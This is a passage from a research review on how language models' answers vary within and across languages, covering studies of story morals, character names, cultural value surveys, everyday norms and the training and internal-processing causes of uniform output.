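If two sets of answers match on 83% of questions, and we would expect 69% from their accuracy alone, the score is 0.45. For all eight models, a model's answers agreed more with its own answers in other languages than with other models' answers in the same language. Cross-language agreement rose with model size and accuracy, and was lower in subjects such as philosophy and sociology than in mathematics and physics.

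Mishra and colleagues also found that different models agreed more with each other in languages with more Wikipedia articles (a correlation of 0.92). This fits the idea that models are most alike in their dominant languages. But the study used exam questions, which are weak evidence about how models respond to requests with many good answers.

Multiple-choice tests may also overstate how consistent a model is. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that answers agreed less across eight languages when the model replied with a short phrase than when it chose from a list. The software always took the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the disagreements, but the fixed rules used to match phrases may have missed some that meant the same thing. The paper treats disagreement between languages as a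 defect and trains models to reduce it, with some success in both formats. If developers adopt such methods, answers will become more similar across languages, even on questions that people in different countries would reasonably answer differently.

### The same lesson in different stories

Wu and Piper fixed the story and asked for the lesson, whereas Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026), in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, fixed the lesson by using a proverb and asked for stories. Four small open-weight models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families, wrote nearly 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs in 15 languages. For each English or Arabic proverb, a model wrote one story from the original and another from a counterpart in a different language, and Alshaalan and colleagues compared the two.

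The stories usually kept the same lesson across languages, but their characters and plots changed. A model wrote about an AI entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in a product when given the English "Ignorance is bliss", and about a traditional artist who learns new techniques when given the counterpart in another language. "More haste, less speed" produced one story about a job applicant who rushes and fails, and another about a café worker who stays calm and succeeds. An Arabic proverb about a caravan that moves on while the dogs bark produced a story about a desert journey, while the German version produced one about a romance writer who ignores distractions.

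Alshaalan and colleagues also measured who holds power in the stories. They scored each character or thing by how much closer its embedding is to words such as "leader" and "control" than to words such as "victim" and "oppressed". Those that act had about the same average score in both versions, but those acted upon scored lower in the stories from counterpart proverbs. The score is a crude measure of social standing because it also covers abstract nouns such as "hardship" and "pity".

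Among 500 pairs of stories with similar meanings, 96% differed in who acts and 69% in who holds power. But Alshaalan and colleagues picked these pairs with a ranking that favoured such differences, so the percentages do not describe the stories in general.

The finding that the lesson stays the same across languages while the story changes is also less informative than it looks. The prompt contains the proverb, so a model that keeps its lesson is only following instructions. A model given "Ignorance is bliss" twice in English may well write about an entrepreneur the first time and an artist the second. Without repeated stories from the same prompt, we cannot tell how many of the changes come from the language. There is also no human baseline, because people did not write stories from the same proverbs.

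The comparison between models is more useful. Stories from different models had an average similarity of 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the pair and the type of prompt. The Phi and Qwen models were the most similar, scoring 0.88 on stories from the same original proverbs. The Llama model's stories from original and counterpart proverbs scored 0.87, so switching language changed its stories about as much as switching between Phi and Qwen. Alshaalan and colleagues suggest that models store proverbs as abstract lessons shared across languages, but they did not examine the models' internal workings.

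### Character names in four languages

Character names can be compared within and across languages. Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted the names in stories that 19 models wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. The table shows the five most common names in each language, with their share of all named characters.

| Language | Most common names |
|---|---|
| English | Elara 18.0%, Tiber 12.3%, Leo 7.5%, Elias 4.8%, Maya 4.5% |
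| Spanish | Leo 9.2%, Elara 5.3%, Elias 5.0%, Luna 4.4%, Ana 3.1% |
| French | Leo 16.6%, Elara 7.1%, Lea 6.6%, Elias 6.4%, Lila 2.6% |
| German | Elias 10.0%, Elara 8.4%, Lina 5.7%, Lena 5.3%, Leo 4.8% |

Elara, Elias and Leo are among the five most common names in every language studied, so at least part of the pattern Hamilton and Mimno found in English stories extends to other languages. But the lists of the 50 most common names have an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.094, so two languages share, on average, eight or nine of their 50 names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that the overused names are largely specific to each language.

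Both descriptions are accurate, because the Jaccard measure counts a rare name as much as a common one. The three shared names alone cover 30% of characters in English and French, 23% in German and 20% in Spanish. By a rough estimate that counts only the names in the table, two characters from English stories have the same name about 5.7% of the time, two from French stories about 4.2%, and one from each about 2.8%. Switching language therefore makes a repeated name less likely, but some names stay common across languages.

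That core is not simply a set of popular names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names is in the official top five. In French, Leo leads both lists, but it accounts for 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of births. Models also differ in which names they repeat across languages. Elias was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's most common name in all four languages, while Gemma 3's most common English name, Tiber, appeared in German as Tiberius but not in Spanish or French.

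The four languages are all European and have overlapping naming traditions, and Leo and Elias are ordinary names in several of them. Stories in Japanese or Arabic would be a harder test. The shares also combine results from 19 models, so they don't separate similarity across languages from similarity between models.

### Evidence that models do behave differently

In July 2026, the magazine The Week reported that Anthropic's Claude is friendlier in Arabic. According to *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026), its Arabic replies contain more polite phrasing, humour and affirmation. The article's summary line compares Claude in Arabic with "other language models", but the underlying research compares Claude's replies across languages.

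Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covers 309,815 anonymised conversations in which users brought a subjective task, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. A statistical method then condensed the labels into four scales, based on which values tend to occur together.

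Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most likely to admit its errors in Dutch. The comparison controls for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so different requests are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and a language's average is a weak predictor of any single reply.

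The labelling is a weak point because Claude may count a polite stock phrase in Arabic as warmth when readers might take it for granted. The users also differ between languages, and the controls do not account for all of those differences. Sending identical requests in all 20 languages and having native speakers rate the replies would address both problems.

Even if the differences are real, they mostly concern manner. A model could give a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker the same three suggestions, but include praise in one reply and objections in the other. The two replies might have very similar embeddings, but the difference in manner can change the message. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The view that a model gives much the same answer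 in every language is therefore more plausible for the ideas in an answer than for the judgement it conveys.

Some other reported differences are only in wording. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's answers in five other languages with its English ones and found the lowest similarity for creative stories (0.049, against 0.250 for discussions of language itself). But the paper measured similarity by comparing runs of characters, so French scores higher than German partly because it shares more vocabulary with English. In the Norwegian study, matching keywords by meaning instead of spelling raised the overlap between different answers from 0.02 to 0.53.

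Political opinions are a better example of content that changes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, and found that the models' positions shifted with the language. The wording of the official translations could have caused this, so the study repeated the test with independent machine translations into Spanish and French. The pattern largely held, and for nearly every model, average answers to the official and machine translations in the same language correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. The exact size of a shift still depended on the translation. The questionnaire measures only how far a model agrees with given statements, so a model could shift its position between languages and still draw on the same few arguments in each.

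## Whether asking in a country's own language brings out its culture

A model's answers can change with the prompting language, as they did on the Political Compass, without becoming more like the answers of people who speak that language. For example, someone curious about weddings in Turkey might ask in Turkish or in English. The hopeful view is that asking in Turkish draws out knowledge of Turkish life that asking in English misses. The sceptical view is that the model expresses the same knowledge and default opinions in either language.

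Asking in a country's own language brings out its culture only if the answers come closer than English ones to what people there think, eat or do. They also have to come closer than answers to an English request that names the country, because otherwise the user could get the same benefit by adding "in Turkey" to the English request. Both comparisons are between languages. Some of the same studies also measured how much a model's answers vary within one language, such as Turkish, which is a separate question.

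### Value surveys in 2023 and 2024

Researchers first tested models with questions from international opinion surveys because people in many countries had already answered them. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), in its review of earlier research, reports that when asked in English with no country specified, the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Telling the model to answer from another country's perspective could bring its answers closer to that country's, but risked stereotypes. Asking in Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not consistently bring them closer.

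AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared four models, prompted in both Arabic and English, with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. All four models' answers were closer to the Americans' answers, and Arabic prompts did not reliably bring them closer to the Egyptians'. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), tested five GPT models and found that their default values were nearest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt often improved the match, but all the prompts were in English, so the study does not show what prompting in another language would add.

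Other early studies found that the prompting language changed the answers but did not necessarily bring them closer to the country's survey results. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, report that a model's values were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between Chinese and English. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) had found similar differences in older models across 13 languages, but those differences did not match the surveys. Cao and colleagues (2023) generally got a better match from an early ChatGPT when they used the country's own language. These studies used different models, questions and countries, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

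### Switching the language or naming the country

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the journal version of the 2025 preprint, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) separately tested the effects of prompting in a country's language and asking for the perspective of someone from that country. They gave ten models 63 questions in the languages of 11 countries, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which yields six scores, including one for individualism. One version of each prompt, in the local language, asked for the perspective of "a human". Another, also in the local language, asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. A third made the same request in English.

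For each question, they correlated the average human answers in every country with the model's answers for the same countries. A correlation of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall from country to country exactly as people's do, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations across all ten models.

| Prompt | Hofstede scores | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
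| Local language, no country named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the country in an English prompt brought out its culture much better than switching to the local language. Naming the country in a local-language prompt worked less well than naming it in English, contrary to the hope that adding the local language would help. The ranking was similar across models.

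Changing the prompting language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a country did. On the World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation across countries divided by the mean averaged 0.21 for people, 0.16 for models prompted only in the local languages and 0.18 for models prompted in English with the country named. The models' answers differed between languages nearly as much as people's answers differ between countries, but the two patterns of differences were mostly unrelated. Measuring only the size of the differences could easily make the models seem culturally sensitive.

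Changing only the prompting language did bring out cultural differences on a few topics. The correlation was 0.55 for the importance of religion, 0.54 for sex before marriage and 0.62 for casual sex. At the other end, it was −0.24 for a question on the benefits of science and technology. A model can have sound knowledge of the countries and still produce a negative correlation. As *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out, it will rank countries backwards if it reads the answer scale in the wrong direction. On abortion, the models gave nearly the same answer in every language (a variation of 0.07), although people's answers differed widely between countries (0.45).

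English prompts that named the country did better on average than local-language prompts, even though the local-language prompts had an advantage. For the World Values Survey, they used the official translations, which sometimes differ slightly in meaning from the English. The German question about casual sex, for example, specifies frequently changing partners. If that wording affected how Germans answered, it could also affect a model prompted in German, but not one prompted in English.

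The language of a prompt can be a weak cue to culture. When the models answered in Arabic with no culture named, their answers across 23 questions had a correlation of 0.26 with those of Egyptians and 0.69 with those of Germans. When the prompt was in English and named Egyptian culture, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39. Naming the culture helped less for Turkey, where answers in English from a "Turkish" perspective still had a correlation of 0.67 with those of Germans. All ten models, including the two from China, leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

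Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also asked every question 12 times, which measures variety within one language. On average, 87% of a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer, and this share hardly changed with the prompting language. The models answered by picking a number on a scale, so the finding may not carry over to stories or advice.

A model can match a country's average well and still produce clichés. Asked to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. A Llama model playing a Russian sometimes began its answers with "Comrade".

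### Dishes, books and other named things

Most users ask models for text rather than numerical survey answers. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what models mention when they describe daily life. They asked seven models for texts of about 50 words on six topics, such as a person from Spain having dinner. The prompts were in 13 languages and covered 19 countries and regions. Each model wrote 500 texts for every combination of language, topic and country.

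To compare these texts, the researchers had to recognise when Korean, Arabic and English texts named the same dish. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out the relevant items in each text, such as dishes or book titles. A program then looked up each item in Wikidata, a public database that gives every entry an identifying number and lists its names in many languages. The program searched in the language of the prompt and, if it found nothing, in English.

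Some names have several entries. "Lemon", for instance, can be a fruit or a film, so the program followed each entry's links to broader categories and kept only the entries that led to the right topic, such as food. Once a Hindi text and an English text are matched to the same number, the researchers can compare them without translating either.

Diversity in this study is the number of different entries in a set of 500 texts, so it measures variety within one language. Diversity averaged 26.5 when the prompt was in the native language of the country described, about 12% higher than the 23.6 average when the prompt was in another language. This fits the idea that text in a country's own language covers more of its everyday life.

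The advantage is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues found many counterexamples across models, languages and topics. The least varied texts were in a local language: *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 English texts about people from the United States and books. English is both the local and the dominant language here, so plentiful training text in a country's own language does not guarantee variety.

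The averages also leave some doubt about what the local language contributes. The figure of 23.6 combines all the other languages, including some that a model may handle badly, so it does not show how the local language compares with English. A dish that appears once also counts the same as one that appears 400 times. But Wikidata may lack entries for some local dishes, which would make the local language's true advantage larger.

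A second measure, cultural specificity, is the share of items that come from the country in question. Even when the prompt named no country, Llama 3.1 8B tended to write about Chinese things in Chinese and Turkish things in Turkish. So the language alone is a cue, though items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared in other languages. Arabic seems to be a particularly weak cue. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* cites a 2024 study that found models favour Western over Arab cultural references even in Arabic tasks.

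Naming the country raised specificity in most cases, and for nearly all countries and models the increase was largest in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models respond more strongly to cultural signals in English. The larger increase may partly be due to a lower starting point, since a Turkish text already contains many Turkish items when the country isn't named and so has less room to gain than an English one. This explanation doesn't apply when English is compared with a third language, such as Thai for a text about Turkey.

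The study also measured a form of cross-language similarity, the overlap between the items a model lists when describing the same country in two languages. The overlap was low, with an average Jaccard similarity between 0.11 and 0.21 depending on the model. At 0.2, two lists of 30 items share ten. For food, ChatGPT's lists overlapped more between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, than between most other pairs.

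These figures make the answers look quite different from language to language, but, as with the models' scores for story morals, there is no comparison between answers in the same language. Each failed look-up lowers the overlap further. None of the 13 languages is from Africa, because the researchers dropped Hausa and Yoruba when open models wrote too poorly in them.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

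A stricter test is whether a model can accurately estimate how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared estimates from four leading models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with survey ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party. People rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and the models had to estimate the average rating in each society.

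For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues computed how widely the societies' averages were spread, both in the survey and in a model's estimates:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

A ratio of 1 means that societies differ as much in the model's answers as in the survey. With English prompts, the mean ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the differences were on average less than half as large as in the survey for every model. Correcting for chance variation in the survey raises the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54, so chance explains little of the gap. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers.

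The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, the average correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5 did fairly well on kissing (0.62) and flirting (0.58), but hardly better than chance on talking (0.07). This may be because people write more about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar.

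All of these results come from English prompts, which might not bring out what the models learned about each culture. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's translations.

| Model | Spread ratio, English | Spread ratio, local language | Share of shortfall removed | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
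| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% | 0.235 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% | 0.145 | 0.268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% | 0.242 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% | 0.304 | 0.427 |

The shortfall is how far a ratio falls below 1. Suppose the survey averages for a scenario have a standard deviation of 1 point. With English prompts, Claude's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the shortfall is 0.59. Local-language prompts raise the standard deviation to 0.82, which removes 0.41 of the shortfall, or 69%, leaving 0.18. For GPT-5, the standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.58, which removes 0.12 of a 0.54 shortfall, leaving 0.42.

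Adding random numbers to a model's estimates would spread them out without making them more accurate, so Eriksson and colleagues calculated how many points of difference in the right direction a model gives, on average, for each point of difference in the survey. For Claude, the local languages doubled the spread of the estimates but raised this slope only from 0.33 to 0.45, so most of the extra spread did not match real differences between societies.

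They then looked for the source of the extra spread by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in Portuguese, Chinese, German and Turkish. If a model gives more lenient ratings in Turkish than in German whichever country it is asked about, then asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German creates a difference that has nothing to do with either country. Asking about all four countries in the same language removes this effect.

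For GPT-5.4, the whole increase in the spread ratio came from giving each country a different language. The ratio was 0.36 in English, averaged 0.36 when all four countries shared one of the other languages, and was 0.75 when each country had its own. Claude's ratio rose from 0.41 in English to about 0.64 with a shared language and 0.80 with separate ones, so part of its increase came from switching away from English and part from giving each country a different language.

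In this smaller test, using the local languages did not clearly improve accuracy. Compared with English, the slope rose by 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini, did not change for Claude, and fell by 0.07 for GPT-5. None of these differences is larger than about one standard error, so they could all be due to chance. With only four countries, the test could also have missed a modest improvement.

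Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a clear comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain any difference between their ratings. Arabic prompts also give a model no hint about which country is meant, so it needs knowledge of how the two societies differ. None of the four models showed that knowledge. For each point of difference between the two countries in the survey, the models' ratings differed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, whereas full knowledge would give a difference of 1. The comparison leaves out kissing, one of the behaviours on which the models are most accurate, because the survey did not ask Saudis about it. Even so, Arabic prompts evidently did not bring out knowledge of Algerian or Saudi norms that English prompts had missed.

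Eriksson and colleagues and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté seem to disagree about what the local language adds once the prompt names a country. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12 in the larger of the two language tests by Eriksson and colleagues, but fell in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's value surveys. The newer models may be more competent in other languages. The tasks also differ, since in one the model predicts other people's average rating and in the other it answers as a Turk or a Brazilian would. In both studies, the local language adds little, if anything, to the effect of naming the country.

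### What English prompts leave out

The hopeful view also depends on English prompts missing something. Wright and colleagues provide evidence of this from 70 million separate claims in 27 models' responses on 155 topics, 125 of them people and events from 12 countries. All the prompts were in English, so the study does not measure what happens when people ask in other languages.

Wright and colleagues measured variety within English by the effective number of different claims that models make per topic, adjusted for coverage. Over the past three years, this number has risen in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Models have therefore become more varied in the facts they give, although Patel and colleagues found that different models' answers to creative requests have become more alike.

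A web search still offers more variety than any of the models. The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Larger models gave fewer different claims than smaller ones. Small models averaged about 1,130, medium-sized models about 910 and large models about 720.

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt, so the language model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. In a statistical model that allows for differences between the 27 systems, retrieval raised the effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600.

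However, retrieval helped topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China more than most. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the US region, and the countries with the most varied search results tended to gain the most (a correlation of 0.73). The documents retrieved therefore limit how culturally varied the answers can be. Searching pages in each country's own language is an obvious next step, and it might help users there more than changing the prompting language.

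Wright and colleagues matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries to find out whose knowledge the models reproduce. The models' claims reflected significantly more of the English articles for five countries, and significantly more of the local-language articles for none. A question about a Brazilian politician, for example, is more likely to bring up what English speakers have written than what Brazilians have.

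The study's design partly explains this result. The researchers chose only topics with a reasonably good English article, and English questions tend to elicit material from English sources. The finding still shows that local-language sources contain claims that English prompts seldom bring out, but not whether the models ever learned those claims. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models the same questions in Portuguese, Hindi or Korean and repeat the matching.

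### A cue to the country

Prompting in a country's language sometimes brings out its culture, and there are two possible explanations. A model may store its knowledge of Turkey largely with the Turkish language, so that only Turkish prompts can retrieve it. Or the knowledge may be available in every language, and Turkish text mainly acts as a hint that the answer should be about Turkey.

The second account fits more of the evidence. It explains why a Turkish prompt that names no country produces Turkish items, and why naming the country in English usually has a stronger effect than switching the language. It also explains why prompting in Arabic cannot help a model distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia. If most of the knowledge were tied to the language, the local language should help a lot even when the prompt names the country. The modest improvements in the table above and the 12% advantage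 in named items suggest that some knowledge may be tied to a language, but not most of it.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same account with evidence from inside the models. It uses steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's internal state to push its answers in a chosen direction. A vector that makes answers more local in one language also works in other languages and on different tasks, which suggests that models don't store culture separately for each language.

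The same paper reports a trade-off between how well answers fit a local culture and how much they vary. Differences between countries can therefore grow while variety within a language shrinks. Someone who asks for dinner ideas in either language and mentions Turkey may get dishes that are more Turkish but less varied.

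## What causes the uniformity

If a model can list dozens of Turkish dishes but keeps suggesting the same few, variety has been lost somewhere between its training text and its answers. The cause could be pretraining, post-training or the way the model processes languages internally. Each may affect variety within a language, similarity across languages, or both.

### Pretraining text

If a model's most common answers form in pretraining, as Fortier and colleagues argue, the mix of pretraining text should matter. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, compared the sentence structures in English stories by six models with those in human stories. Over 99% of the structures the models used also occurred in human writing, but the models used only 35% (Llama) to 75% (Qwen) of those that people used. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models'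 pretraining data contained too little fiction. Over 80% of the pretraining data of OLMo, one of the six models, came from web pages and less than 0.3% from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books.

The study also found more varied stories from Qwen2.5, whose developers filtered its data only for quality, than from three models with stricter filters. But the six models it compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. If less varied training text does lead to less varied answers, models should give less varied answers in languages with little training text than in English.

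### Post-training

Researchers broadly agree that post-training narrows English answers, but they disagree about which stage causes this. Guo and colleagues compared OLMo's continuations of English story prompts at different stages of its training. Fine-tuning on written examples barely changed the variety of its vocabulary, sentence structure or meaning. Preference optimisation then made its sentence structures less varied but its vocabulary more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a similar finding by Liu that fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it.

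Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that Olmo 3's largest losses of diversity came at fine-tuning. The two studies disagree partly because they measured diversity differently. Guo and colleagues took one story per prompt and compared stories from different prompts, so a model that always gave the same story to the same prompt could still score well. Karouzos and colleagues compared repeated answers to one prompt, which measures output diversity in the sense used here.

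The training examples differ too. The Olmo 3 version that answers directly started from a copy of the reasoning version, whose answers fine-tuning had already made less varied. Further fine-tuning on examples from more varied sources restored about 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to that of the target data. The variety of the examples therefore probably matters more than fine-tuning itself.

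Both OLMo studies found that vocabulary can become more varied while content narrows. In creative writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This loss of variety in content came with a large gain in quality, since an AI judge preferred the reasoning version's stories to the base model's over 97% of the time.

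Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training also makes a simulated population more uniform. They compared five pairs of small models, one with preference training and one without. Each model played 150 people and named, twice, the colour it associated with each of 199 words. People who do this task disagree with one another more than with their own earlier choices. The score for a word captures that difference:

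conceptual diversity = average over people of |disagreement with oneself − disagreement between people| / √2

Random answers score low because a random respondent disagrees with itself as much as with others. People scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a small part of the gap between models and people.

In Murthy and colleagues' other task, the models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by 0.08. Some models were excluded because they gave too many invalid answers, which left three complete pairs for the colour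 task and four for the similarity task.

All of this evidence is in English. The training methods would work the same way on Polish examples, so heavy post-training in Polish should narrow Polish answers. But nobody has measured how far the narrowing from English examples carries over to other languages, so the expectation that non-dominant languages keep more variety is untested.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) placed 21 models' answers to everyday requests on two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In English, almost every model leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival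 values. Partial carry-over across languages would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the pretraining text. The pattern also describes the average position of the answers, not how much they vary within a language.

Davey and colleagues suspect that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers than the multilingually tuned Aya Expanse models because of lighter preference training, but the model families also differ in other ways.

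### Raters who prefer familiar answers

Preference training could narrow answers even if it worked perfectly, because raters may like what they already know. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this *typicality bias* and argues that it is a main cause of the narrowing. The usual mathematical description of preference training shows how a mild bias can have a large effect. Training seeks high ratings but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. The best solution gives each answer y the probability

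P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y) × exp(rating(y) / β)

Suppose the rating is the answer's quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α × ln P_start(y). Then

P_new(y) ∝ P_start(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Among equally good answers, the starting probabilities are now raised to a power greater than one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The "river" metaphor from the earlier example would again rise from 60% to 83%, even though raters think it is no better than the others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more ratings does not remove such effects.

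Typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation, because some narrowing occurs before any ratings are used. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied English stories from two model families, measuring how predictable each family's stories were to a base model from the other family. By the end of post-training, one family's stories were about 8% less surprising per token and the other's were 24% less. Almost all of the change came during fine-tuning, before preference optimisation.

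Developers also use models as raters, so narrowed models might reward narrow writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from every training stage of each family judge pairs of stories by the other family. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The data don't rule out a shift of up to about five points for the most unequal pairs. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop in small models, but the study didn't test human raters or any preference for familiar text that a judge already has after pretraining.

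AI judges may favour text to which they assign a high probability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges favour answers from their own model family, and that this advantage shrinks by 61% after adjusting for the probability the judge assigns to each text.

Under this explanation, the effect in other languages depends on who rates the answers. Polish and Korean raters would probably find different answers familiar, so ratings from each country could reduce the variety within each language while keeping the two sets of answers distinct. Ratings mostly from English speakers, or from a model that learned mostly from English, would pull both languages towards the same answers.

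### English-like processing inside the model

Another possible cause is that models choose what to say in an internal form close to English and only then put it into the prompting language. Researchers look for this with the *logit lens*. A model normally turns only its last layer's numbers into a word. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer:

word at layer j = the most probable token under softmax(W × norm(h_j))

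Here h_j is the list of numbers at layer j, *norm* rescales it, W is the table that gives each vocabulary token a score, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) decoded the middle layers of Llama 2 models into words. When a model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers decoded to the English "flower" before the last layer produced the Chinese character. The paper proposes that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and does not conclude that the model first translates into English.

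In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied open-ended sentences instead of single words. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in its middle layers before it produced the French words. Grammatical words such as "le" and "du" did not pass through English first. In Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on the widest range of languages of the four.

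Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English words in the middle layers influence the answer or are only a by-product. They used steering vectors to push a model towards a topic, such as animals, while it wrote in a language other than English. Vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the output language. If concepts inside the model were neutral between languages, both kinds of vector should have worked about equally well.

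The language a model works in internally seems to depend on the mix of languages in its training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared models trained mostly on English with models that were trained mostly on another language or given further training in one. Schut and colleagues cite this line of research as showing that two models trained heavily on Japanese work mainly in Japanese internally.

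If a model selects concepts such as "lake" and "sun" before it selects the language to express them in, its French and German stories will tend to contain the same things. This predicts high similarity across languages, but it doesn't predict that French answers vary less than English ones, since both would draw on the same range of content.

However, an English-like internal form doesn't have to make the content culturally English. A model can represent a Turkish dish in a form close to English and still choose it because the prompt is in Turkish, and models do mention more Turkish things in Turkish. It is also untested whether the internal form affects how uniform the answers are. Aya and Gemma models differ greatly in how often they pass through English, but in Wu and Piper's study their story morals were similar across languages to almost the same degree. These two findings come from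 studies that used different Gemma versions and very different tasks, so they are only a reason to measure both in the same models.

### Reinforcement learning that pulls reasoning into English

Models that write out their reasoning can also switch to English visibly. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this *cross-lingual collapse*. The paper describes training three small models on school maths problems translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, with rewards only for correct answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. Attempts that stray into English are more often correct, so training makes the model use English more, which gives later training more English attempts to reinforce.

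After Llama 3.2 3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. OLMo 2, the most English-centred of the three models, largely stopped writing in all five languages. The other two kept Chinese and Japanese. Llama also kept most of its Thai but lost Ukrainian, whereas Qwen 2.5 kept Ukrainian and lost Thai, so the amount of data available in a language does not alone predict which languages a model will stop using. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Qwen still wrote 94% Korean words after training on Korean school problems, but only 14.5% when harder problems were added.

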